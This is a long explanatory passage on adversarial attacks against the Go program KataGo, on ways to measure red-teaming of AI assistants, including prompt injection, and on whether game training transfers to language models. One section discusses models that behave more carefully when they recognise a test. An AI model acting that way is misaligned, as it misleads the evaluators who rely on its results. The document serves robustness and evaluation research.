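A copy of KataGo misjudges the ring in the same way, so its evaluation does not favour moves towards capturing it. Reaching the position also takes moves that would lose against almost any other opponent. Strong players avoid such moves, so large rings seldom appear in the training games.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the network learns a rule of thumb for judging whether a group of stones is safe. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. An eye is usually false, and can be destroyed, if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb works for ordinary groups but fails for some that loop back on themselves. Wu says people usually grasp the exception after a few examples, while a network needs many examples in many variations.

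A discussion titled *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* offers a more mechanical explanation. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network has to count the empty points next to it. Around a large ring, it may count the same points two or three times and so rate the group as safe. Counting correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and training gives little reward for this because large rings are so rare.

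### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to remove the weakness, then trained new attackers against each repaired program.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which an attack on a ring was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. But the attacker recovered with further training, and Tseng and colleagues later found a new kind of attack.

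In this "gift" attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently for nothing, and then needs to take one back. The rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had been as good as captured survives. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, eight times the number at which KataGo becomes superhuman. A KataGo developer who commented on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this work, had checked the network's predictions and found that they did not change with the version of the repetition rule. That rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and the arrangement of stones used in the attack is usually harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

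For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but not the last attacker or one the team trained separately.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which process each part of the board together with its neighbours, and this might explain why they misjudge a large ring. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but also lost to attacks on rings. A local view of the board therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The researchers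 suspect that self-play itself contributes to the weakness, because playing an opponent that chooses moves in the same way does little to make a program explore.

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
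| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer (a new program) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's May 2024 network had more defensive training than the December 2023 one, but it lost more often at 65,536 visits. The two networks faced different attackers, so this does not show that the training made it weaker. Each loss rate is only a lower limit on how often the best attacker could win.

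### Whether costlier attacks are a gain

Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that all three defences made attacks harder. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days of training to reach a 97.3% win rate at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the May 2023 network, and it reached only 47%. They think it plausible that much more defensive training of this kind would make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. Real attackers have limited budgets, so increasing the compute an attack needs is useful even if no defence is perfect.

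How much protection a higher price gives depends on whether each attacker must pay it in full. At a hypothetical $1 per GPU-hour, 2,223 GPU-days would cost about $53,000, which would deter most people. But the attack only has to be found once. If 1,000 people copied it, the cost would come to $53 each, and those who learned to play it by hand would need no GPUs. A higher price protects best when each target needs its own attack, or when the developer can repair the system before a successful attack spreads.

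The attackers also still used much less computing power than the networks they beat. The gift attacker used 6% as much, and the last attacker of the nine rounds used 26%. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as teaching KataGo to resist them. Reducing the computing power needed to find varied attacks would therefore help a developer more than reducing the amount needed to defend against them.

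### KataGo in 2026

Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. Rings vary in size, the eyes they contain, how many empty points surround them and how many other groups are involved, so training on thousands of combinations still leaves out others.

The Go teacher Nate Morse is less worried. He told Lantz, in *Go Lives*, that the obvious ring attacks no longer work. He thinks KataGo has many other weaknesses, but expects each to be short-lived because the developers can train it on them. He and Wu agree on the facts more than it may seem. Repairing each weakness after someone reports it is good enough for a hobbyist who wants a strong practice partner, but would not be for a system that could do serious harm the first time it failed.

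In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin did not use a ring attack, and he began each game with a two-stone head start, which Morse values at about 18 points. He won the last game by 11.5 points, so KataGo had made up some of the difference. The match measured how large a head start the best human needs in something close to ordinary play, and it provides little evidence about what a specialised attacker could do.

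KataGo's networks have also changed. Its training site announced a very strong large network in April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, describes a new transformer design that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is encouraging, but the 2025 transformer's 78% loss rate shows that a new design may not remove the weakness. Wu and Morse judged KataGo from known positions and ordinary use. Only an attacker trained against the 2026 networks would show how much harder they are to exploit.

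### What random trials cannot show

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it as an opponent and for analysis. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Years of ordinary use had tested its average-case performance extensively but had barely tested its worst case.

Suppose KataGo misjudges a ring in one ordinary game in 10 million. A tester who plays 30,000 ordinary games has a 99.7% chance of seeing no such failure. If the tester sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 games, which is correct for ordinary games. An attacker can still cause the failure in 97% of games by choosing positions deliberately.

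A developer needs both a failure rate from a random sample of normal use and an attack success rate from a deliberate search. Averaging the two would give a figure that applies to neither ordinary users nor attackers.

### Success against effort

A single attack success rate also hides how hard the attacker tried. Imagine two AI assistants, each tested on the same large set of scenarios. Assistant A has a small weakness everywhere, so each attempt succeeds 1% of the time in every scenario. Assistant B has no weakness in 80% of the scenarios, but each attempt succeeds 20% of the time in the rest. If attempts are independent, the expected share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts is:

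A(k) = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

B(k) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ)

| Attempts per scenario | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| 22 | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20.0% |

A looks four times as safe as B when attackers get one attempt, but with 100 attempts they break A in three times as many scenarios. The ranking reverses at about 22 attempts, so A would rank as safer in a test that stops at ten, even though it does worse against a patient attacker. A company worried about careless users might still prefer A, but one whose assistant handles payments would probably prefer B and could block the one-fifth of scenarios where B is weak.

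Plotting such a curve costs no more than running the largest test, because the tester can record the attempt at which each scenario first breaks. If the attempts are independent repeats, their order carries no information and there is a more precise method. With *c* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains at least one success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

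C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Four successes in 200 attempts give an 18.7% chance of breaking the scenario within ten attempts. The formula does not suit an attacker that learns from each response, because the attacker's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. The curve also gives no information about budgets larger than those tested, so a scenario that survived 100 attempts might break on attempt 101.

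A similar reversal occurred in Go, where the defender's search mattered as well as the attacker's. At 256 visits, KataGo with nine rounds of defensive training was easier to exploit than the original. A new attacker passed a 60% win rate against it after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the first ring attacker did against the original network. At 4,096 visits, however, the original lost 97.3% of games to its attacker, while the trained version lost only 4% to the new attacker, which had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days. Someone who tested only at 256 visits would have concluded that the defensive training had failed.

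Another attacker won 42% of games against the trained version even at 65,536 visits, so the 4% is not its true failure rate. A fair curve plots the best result that any attacker achieved at each level of effort.

### A new attacker after each fix

After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker that had exploited this mistake lost all 1,000 of its games. By the rule of three, its chance of winning a game was below 0.3%. The next attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the same repaired program, with KataGo playing without search. Rerunning the old attack had confirmed that the repair worked as intended, but not that the program was safe from other attacks.

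A new attacker can fail even when the defence is weak. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained to beat. The ninth attacker later beat every version, including those three, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers got stuck on poor strategies. A developer who had stopped after round eight would have wrongly taken the eighth attacker's poor results as evidence of a good defence.

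Starting several attackers from different points reduces this risk. The team developed the gift attack from an early copy of the ring attacker, saved before it had learned the ring attack, so that it would explore. Each attacker should also have at least as much access and computing power as the one that found the original failure. If an attacker with a tenth of that computing power fails, the repair may only have made the attack require a little more computation.

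*AutoDojo* (2026) applies the same principle to prompt injection. It rewrites its attacks until they get past the defence in place, instead of using a fixed list. If a developer trains a detector on those attacks, AutoDojo runs again against the improved detector. The strongest defences it tested restricted where an agent may get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Rewording an attack does not get round such a restriction. For example, an agent might accept a payment address only from the user and never from a web page.

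### Holding out whole kinds of attack

Developers often split a collection of attacks at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. Suppose a collection has ten kinds of attack with 100 examples each, and a random 80% goes into training. Each kind then contributes about 80 examples to training and 20 to the test, so a defender that resists 99% of attacks of familiar kinds and 60% of unfamiliar kinds will score about 99%. If the developer instead keeps two whole kinds out of training and tests on those, the score will be about 60%, which better predicts how the defender will do against a new kind of attack. OpenAI did this in part when it kept programming agents out of the GPT-Red attacks used to train GPT-5.6.

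Deciding whether two attacks are of different kinds takes judgement. A person sees the ring attacks in Go as one trick and can follow the same advice to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to resist several variants and still lost to the next one. The test should therefore include both unfamiliar variants of a known attack and attacks that work differently, such as the gift attack.

The ranking of defences can also change with the kind of attack. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduced AdvGame, compared it with Self-RedTeam on a Qwen model. PAIR, an automated attacker that writes readable prompts, succeeded 37.2% of the time against the Self-RedTeam version and 7.2% against the AdvGame version. GCG, which adds strings of mostly meaningless characters, succeeded 23.4% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame. The small GCG difference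 could be due to chance, but AdvGame's large advantage against PAIR did not extend to GCG. AdvGame's developers had concentrated on readable attacks, where their defence was strongest.

*Position* (2025) describes a long history of new attacks defeating defences in other machine-learning systems. Researchers used adversarial training to defend against one-step attacks, others then devised multi-step attacks, and later attacks broke the defence against those too. An attacker needs only one method that the developer did not prepare for.

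### When a model recognises the test

KataGo plays the same way whether its opponent is a customer or a researcher, because a board position doesn't show who placed the stones. A language model reads emails, file names and instructions, any of which may reveal that the situation is artificial, as happened with Irarrázaval's email assistant. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a clean result may only show how it behaves when it has that suspicion, and not how it behaves in real use.

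In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *r* of *n* clean trials, only the remaining n(1 − r) provide evidence about normal use, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes:

3 / (n(1 − r))

If Irarrázaval's assistant behaved more cautiously once it suspected a test, only the first 500 or so emails count, and the bound rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170, even if those emails were independent. Sending the assistant another 6,000 emails while it still suspected a test would not lower the bound.

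Testers seldom know *r*. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and then act as it would have anyway. A more direct method is to run each scenario twice, once as written and once without the obvious clues, such as an invented company name or a file labelled "secret". Suppose a model passes both versions of 288 scenarios but fails another 12 only when the clues are removed. If the clues made no difference, the chance that all 12 failures would occur in the version without them is 1 in 4,096. The tester should then discard the results from the version with clues and report the failure rate from the other version, which is 12 in 300, or 4%.

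If the two versions give the same result, the model may have ignored the clues, or it may have recognised both versions as tests from something the tester overlooked. Recordings of real use, with private details removed, make better starting points than invented scenarios because they contain fewer such signs. Recognising a test can also raise the failure rate. A model that takes a scenario for a hacking puzzle may break rules that it would follow in real use, so testers need to reproduce a failure from an obviously artificial test in a realistic one before treating it as a forecast.

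## Measuring whether game training helps on other tasks

Skill from self-play can be very narrow. DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each board game, and KataGo still loses to attacks that rarely occur in ordinary Go. Language models might generalise better, because the same network that plays a game also answers mathematics questions and writes code. After training language models on simple games, several teams have reported *transfer*, which is improvement on kinds of tasks not used in training. Researchers disagree about how far the improvement extends and whether the games taught the models anything new.

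### Four levels of transfer

Suppose a model has trained on tic-tac-toe. A tester could look for improvement at four levels, each further from the training than the one before:

- **New instances:** games of tic-tac-toe that take a course the model has not seen.
- **New games:** Snake, for example, which has different rules and a different goal.
- **Written reasoning problems:** a competition mathematics question, with no opponent and no moves.
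- **Practical work:** repairing a bug in a real software project.

Success on new instances shows that the model did more than memorise its training games, but it is weak evidence that the model will write better code. Papers often use "generalisation" for all four, so a reader has to check what the researchers tested.

### SPIRAL

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. In the negotiation game, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, whose values differ between the players. One model plays both sides, with its current side given in the prompt. On each turn it writes its reasoning and then a move. The winner gets +1 at the end, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0.

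The two sides don't always have equal chances. By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of games, so its average reward was 0.624 − 0.376, or about +0.25, and the second player's was about −0.25. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average *b* for each game *G* and role *p*, and subtracts it from the reward *R*:

b(G, p) ← 0.95 · b(G, p) + 0.05 · R

advantage = R − b(G, p)

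With these averages, the first player gets an advantage of 0.75 for a win and the second player gets 1.25, because winning is harder for the second player. Without the correction, training would reinforce the first player's moves partly because that player went first.

Without the correction, the models' mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. By about step 200, they had stopped writing out their reasoning and replied with little more than a move such as "bet". With the correction, they kept reasoning through all 400 steps.

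Liu and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies of these models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives average scores over the eight tests. A "base" model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions.

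| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Base was consistent across three separate training runs, which averaged 44.5 with a margin of about half a point. A model trained to imitate 52,000 games also scored 39.7, so more examples did not close the gap. The gains varied greatly between models. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4.

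Ordinary mathematics training did slightly better than game training. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, its average score rose to 46.0. Further training on games raised it to 48.1, which suggests that the two are partly complementary, although that model also had more training.

### What the opponents and new games add

The choice of opponent made a large difference. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 34.0 to 43.4. Training on the same game against a fixed model lowered the score, to 33.4 with Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite as the opponent and 29.6 with Mistral-Small-3. The model trained against Gemini raised its win rate against that opponent from zero to 62.5% but did not get better at mathematics. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random.

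SPIRAL also improved play in games the model had never practised. On a 5×5 tic-tac-toe board, its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 5.5% to 27.3%, compared with 17.8% after imitation. In three entirely new games, the changes looked dramatic:

| New game | Base model | After SPIRAL | Instruction-trained Qwen, no SPIRAL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
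| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

In the last column, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, but not on these games, did almost as well. The base model had also lost more often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a program choosing legal moves at random. It probably failed at basics such as giving a valid move, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to take part in a game at all.

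Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures are weak evidence that the habits carried over from the games, because working through cases is standard practice in mathematics and the model could have learned it from textbooks.

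### Games, mathematics and code with one recipe

SPIRAL's comparison of games with mathematics used only one collection of problems and did not include programming. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared games, mathematics and programming more directly. Its 362 game tasks include mazes, dungeon exploration, survival games and arcade games. Each task shows the board as a grid of text characters, with a key explaining the symbols. The model plays against the game rather than a copy of itself, so this is game training without self-play.

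A study trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. All three used the same learning rule and learning rate, with 1,024 attempts per training step. On new instances of the training games, the game-trained model's average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. The main transfer test was Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that a program can check. Each model made three attempts at each of 3,100 problems, with up to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer.

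| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

Training on games therefore did at least as well as training on mathematics here. The lead of 1.19 points has a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02, but that interval reflects only variation in test problems and attempts, not variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once. If scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, and a lead of 1.19 could easily be due to chance.

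The ranking also depended on the token limit for answers. Mathematics training was ahead at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the two kinds of training were too close to separate at 16,000. Even at 32,000, the mathematics model solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.74% against 74.19%), though that difference could be chance.

Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The untrained model hit the limit in 22.55% of its answers, and game training cut this by 16 points to 6.54%. If every cut-off answer was wrong, and just under half of the additional finished answers were right, this would account for the whole gain of 7.44 points. But training on mathematics and programming also reduced cut-off answers, so the reduction doesn't explain why game training helped more.

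On tests further from puzzles, game training made no clear difference:

| Test | Before | After game training | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena (competition mathematics) | 78.55% | 78.42% | −2.46 to +2.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 9.60% | 7.20% | −4.80 to 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 7.99% | 8.85% | −1.56 to +3.30 |

These results are inconclusive and don't show that game training has no effect. The MathArena interval makes a gain of more than about two points unlikely for this model. On software repairs, the effect could still be anything from a loss of several points to a small gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, lmgame-Bench (2025), which reported that training on Sokoban or Tetris helped a model use a simulated shopping site. Whether game training helps on practical tasks may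 therefore depend on the game and the task.

### When one game makes another worse

An average score can hide the fact that training made a model worse at some tasks. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual puzzles and games, trained a model on one kind at a time and tested it on the others. The table gives their results for four games, with scores multiplied by 100. In FrozenLake, the player crosses ice without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes that can get permanently stuck, and in 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together.

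| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on any of the games improved performance on FrozenLake. On the other games, a model gained far more from practising the game itself than from practising a different one. A model trained on FrozenLake almost solved it, but its score on 2048 fell by 2.7 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the training taught cautious, local moves, which work poorly for organising a whole board of tiles.

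Meng and colleagues found the same problem among puzzles that need only one answer. Training on geometry lowered the score for combinatorial puzzles by 3.4 points and for algorithmic tasks by 1.1. They conclude that training on a category with varied skills transfers broadly, while narrow training can hurt performance. They measure breadth by adding up a category's gains on all six targets. The "cognition" category, which includes mental rotation and completing visual patterns, has the highest total at 33.1 points, and geometry has the lowest at 17.1.

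However, those totals include each category's gain on its own held-out tasks, which is hardly broad transfer. Without those gains, cognition falls to 16.4, fifth of the six, and algorithmic tasks lead with 27.8. This recalculation slightly disadvantages cognition, because the other categories' totals still include their gains on cognition tasks, which were larger than most. Geometry comes last either way, so the warning about narrow training is better supported than the claim about which training is best.

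### Arcade games and visual mathematics

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on games improves a model's performance on mathematics with diagrams. Its method, ViGaL, trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, on 36,000 examples from each of two games. In Snake, the model is given a board with two snakes and must name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it is given two views of an object and must identify whether the object was turned 90° or 180°. Another program produced the Snake positions, so this too is game training without self-play.

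After training on both games, the model's average on three sets of visual mathematics problems rose from 47.7 to 50.6. MM-Eureka, a version of the same model trained on mathematics, scored 50.1. The model's average on two geometry tests rose from 44.8 to 57.1, compared with 28.4 for MM-Eureka. MM-Eureka's average was low because it scored 3.8 on one of the tests. On the other it scored 53.1, slightly above the game-trained model. The original model had scored 45.6 on the test where MM-Eureka scored 3.8, so the low score may reflect a problem with the form of MM-Eureka's answers more than its geometry.

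The total score on seven unfamiliar Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra 998 points came from Ms. Pacman. Adding up raw scores gives the most weight to whichever game awards the most points. Scores rose in five games, stayed the same in Pong and fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

ViGaL's training prompts also contained some mathematics, in hints written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without the hints, Snake training raised the average score on mathematics, geometry and questions about scenes of 3D blocks from 49.1 to 59.5. With them, the average reached 62.3, so the hints account for only a small part of the gain.

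### Rewarding reasoning that might transfer

A player can win by a trick that works in only one game, and SPIRAL rewards that win as much as any other. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that could be useful elsewhere. GPT-4 reads a game and gives the reasoning two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general principles, such as comparing expected values. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. The method then changes SPIRAL's advantage *A* to:

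φ · A + 0.2 · ψ

A win with an advantage of 0.75 counts for 0.95 when φ = 1 and ψ = 1, but only 0.15 when φ = 0.2 and ψ = 0. A drawback of multiplying by φ is that training discourages general reasoning more strongly than game-specific reasoning when both lose. With ψ = 0, a loss with an advantage of −0.75 still counts for −0.75 if the reasoning was general (φ = 1), but for 0 if it was entirely specific to the game (φ = 0).

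Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%. On the 2023 AMC, the trained model scored 60%, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 45% for the team's rerun of SPIRAL. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it scored 10 points higher than the untrained model.

The competition results are uncertain. On the AIME set, which has 30 problems, the score rose from three right answers to six. The AMC set has 40 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight points. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per problem, which gives a steadier estimate on such small tests, and found that SPIRAL raised the AMC score from 42.4% to 61.6%. Feng and colleagues, however, found that it lowered the score.

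Feng and colleagues rescored about 200 games with Claude and Gemini and found substantial agreement with GPT-4. This shows that different models identify the same qualities in the reasoning, but not whether those qualities cause transfer. The method also loses one advantage of self-play, because it depends on another model's judgement as well as on the rules of the game.

### Whether the games taught anything new

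A model may be able to solve a problem and still get it wrong in a test. It may stop too early, fail to follow the instructions or put its answer where the grading program does not check. Almost any kind of training might correct these faults. On this view, games bring out abilities the model already had from earlier training.

The strongest support comes from experiments with meaningless rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so at least in that case, most of the gain did not require any.

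Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is *clipping*, a common rule that limits how much a training step can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards might then strengthen whatever the model already tended to write. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that this effect is too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. They found that clipping makes answers more predictable, which only sometimes helps.

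Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or even harmed it. Chen and colleagues found gains in some Llama models, so memorisation cannot be the only cause.

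*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader account, in which a prompt can draw out a useful way of working that the model is already capable of, and random rewards can then reinforce it by chance. Its experiments include training a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

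The way testers read answers can create a similar illusion. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Before training, a model might write "The correct answer is B". Afterwards, it would put the B in a marked box, where some grading programs look. On 500 science questions, a program that read only the box reported a gain of 30.6 points, while one that accepted either form reported 9.8. Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the change in format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. It accounted for almost none of the gain in one larger pair that was trained differently.

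### How well this explains the game results

Several of SPIRAL's results fit this explanation. The gains were largest in base models, and an ordinary instruction-trained model played the new games almost as well. Liu and colleagues gave the base model worked examples in its prompt but tested the trained models without any. The examples may have helped the base model, in which case the true gain is larger than reported, or they may have suited it badly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that two Qwen2.5 base models scored much lower with the official chat format, so a starting score can depend heavily on the prompt.

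Answer format is unlikely to explain all of SPIRAL's gains. Lyu found that format mattered most in multiple-choice tests and hardly at all in written mathematics, where the models already put their answers in boxes. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics scores by an average of 10.5 points, about as much as its scores on the two multiple-choice tests. The model's score on the 2025 AIME also rose, from 6.2 to 13.3, whereas the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on that competition.

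The failure of training against fixed opponents also suggests that not just any practice with the games brings out existing abilities. If it did, playing against Gemini should have helped. But playing against a fixed or random opponent is different from receiving random rewards, and Liu and colleagues did not test self-play with the game results replaced by coin tosses.

When Xie and colleagues trained ViGaL on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct, its average score was about 50, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 with the right labels. Correct labels therefore mattered a great deal for that model. This doesn't prove that the game taught new reasoning, because accurate rewards may be better at drawing out what a model already knows.

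Developers need to know whether training on games teaches a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. If it only brings out existing abilities, adding more games will eventually stop helping, and if a better prompt produces the same improvement, the training wastes computing power. The same doubt applies to proposer-solver training, where Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics were close to those from ordinary instruction training.

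### Designing a fair test

A transfer test needs comparison models that each remove one possible explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The untrained model with the best available prompt | The original prompt hid what the model could do |
| The same game training with coin-toss rewards | Any training of this kind would help |
| Training rewarded only for finishing in the right format | The model learned to present its answers better |
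| Imitation of recorded games | Reading about games is enough |
| Game training against a fixed opponent | Self-play is unnecessary |
| Training on mathematics or code | Ordinary training would help as much |

A model might score 34 with a plain prompt and 38 with a better one. With the better prompt, it might score 40 after training with random rewards, or 44 if it is trained on real games instead. A paper could report a gain of 10 points, but only 4 of them depend on the results of the games. If training on mathematics raises the score to 45, a developer who wants better mathematics has little reason to choose games.

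The tester should give all the models the same prompts and keep every answer. As Lyu shows, rescoring stored answers with a second grading program can reveal a change in answer format without any new training. The tester can also count how many answers were cut off at the length limit.

The three GlyphBench models trained on the same number of attempts, but the one trained on games probably used much more computing power. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 73 turns and 2.15 million tokens per game in GlyphBench's standard tasks, counting the prompts it reread. A mathematics answer in the same project could have at most 32,768 tokens. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of processor-hours and run each as efficiently as possible.

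Qwen models respond unusually well to some kinds of training, so a result that appears only in Qwen is weak evidence about other models. A test should include at least two model families, with a base model and an instruction-trained model from each. Each condition also needs repeated training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is half a point, three runs per method would give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference between two methods. Three runs would then be enough to detect a gap of 1.5 points, but not one of half a point.

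Testers should report scores across the whole range of output budgets, because GlyphBench's ranking changed between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A company that pays for every token may care most about the scores at small budgets. Testers should also list the score on each task, including any that got worse.

Practical tasks need to be numerous and neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Qwen3.5-4B repaired fewer than 10% of the software faults before game training, which left few successes to compare. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gave an interval 4.8 percentage points wide, and halving that width would take about 2,000 tasks. Testing a larger model that starts near 50% would show more clearly whether game training changes its work. However, its results would vary more from task to task, so the test would need even more tasks for the same precision in percentage points.

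## Moving self-play beyond games

Go gives a learner an opponent with the opposite goal, rules that a program can apply exactly, and an undisputed final score. Tasks outside games rarely have all three. A household robot has to help its owner rather than compete, a driving program practises in a simulation that omits some real road conditions, and no program can reliably tell a good essay from a bad one. Researchers have tried self-play without each of these features, and a different part of the method fails in each case.

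### When the other player is a partner

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who has learned an equilibrium strategy can use it against anyone. If two programs that have learned different equilibria play each other, each can expect the value of the game. This does not hold for games in which both players want the same result. If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true if everyone drives on the right, but drivers from the two groups will crash into each other. Self-play training may well converge in such games, but copies of one program can settle on a convention that no outsider knows.

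*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

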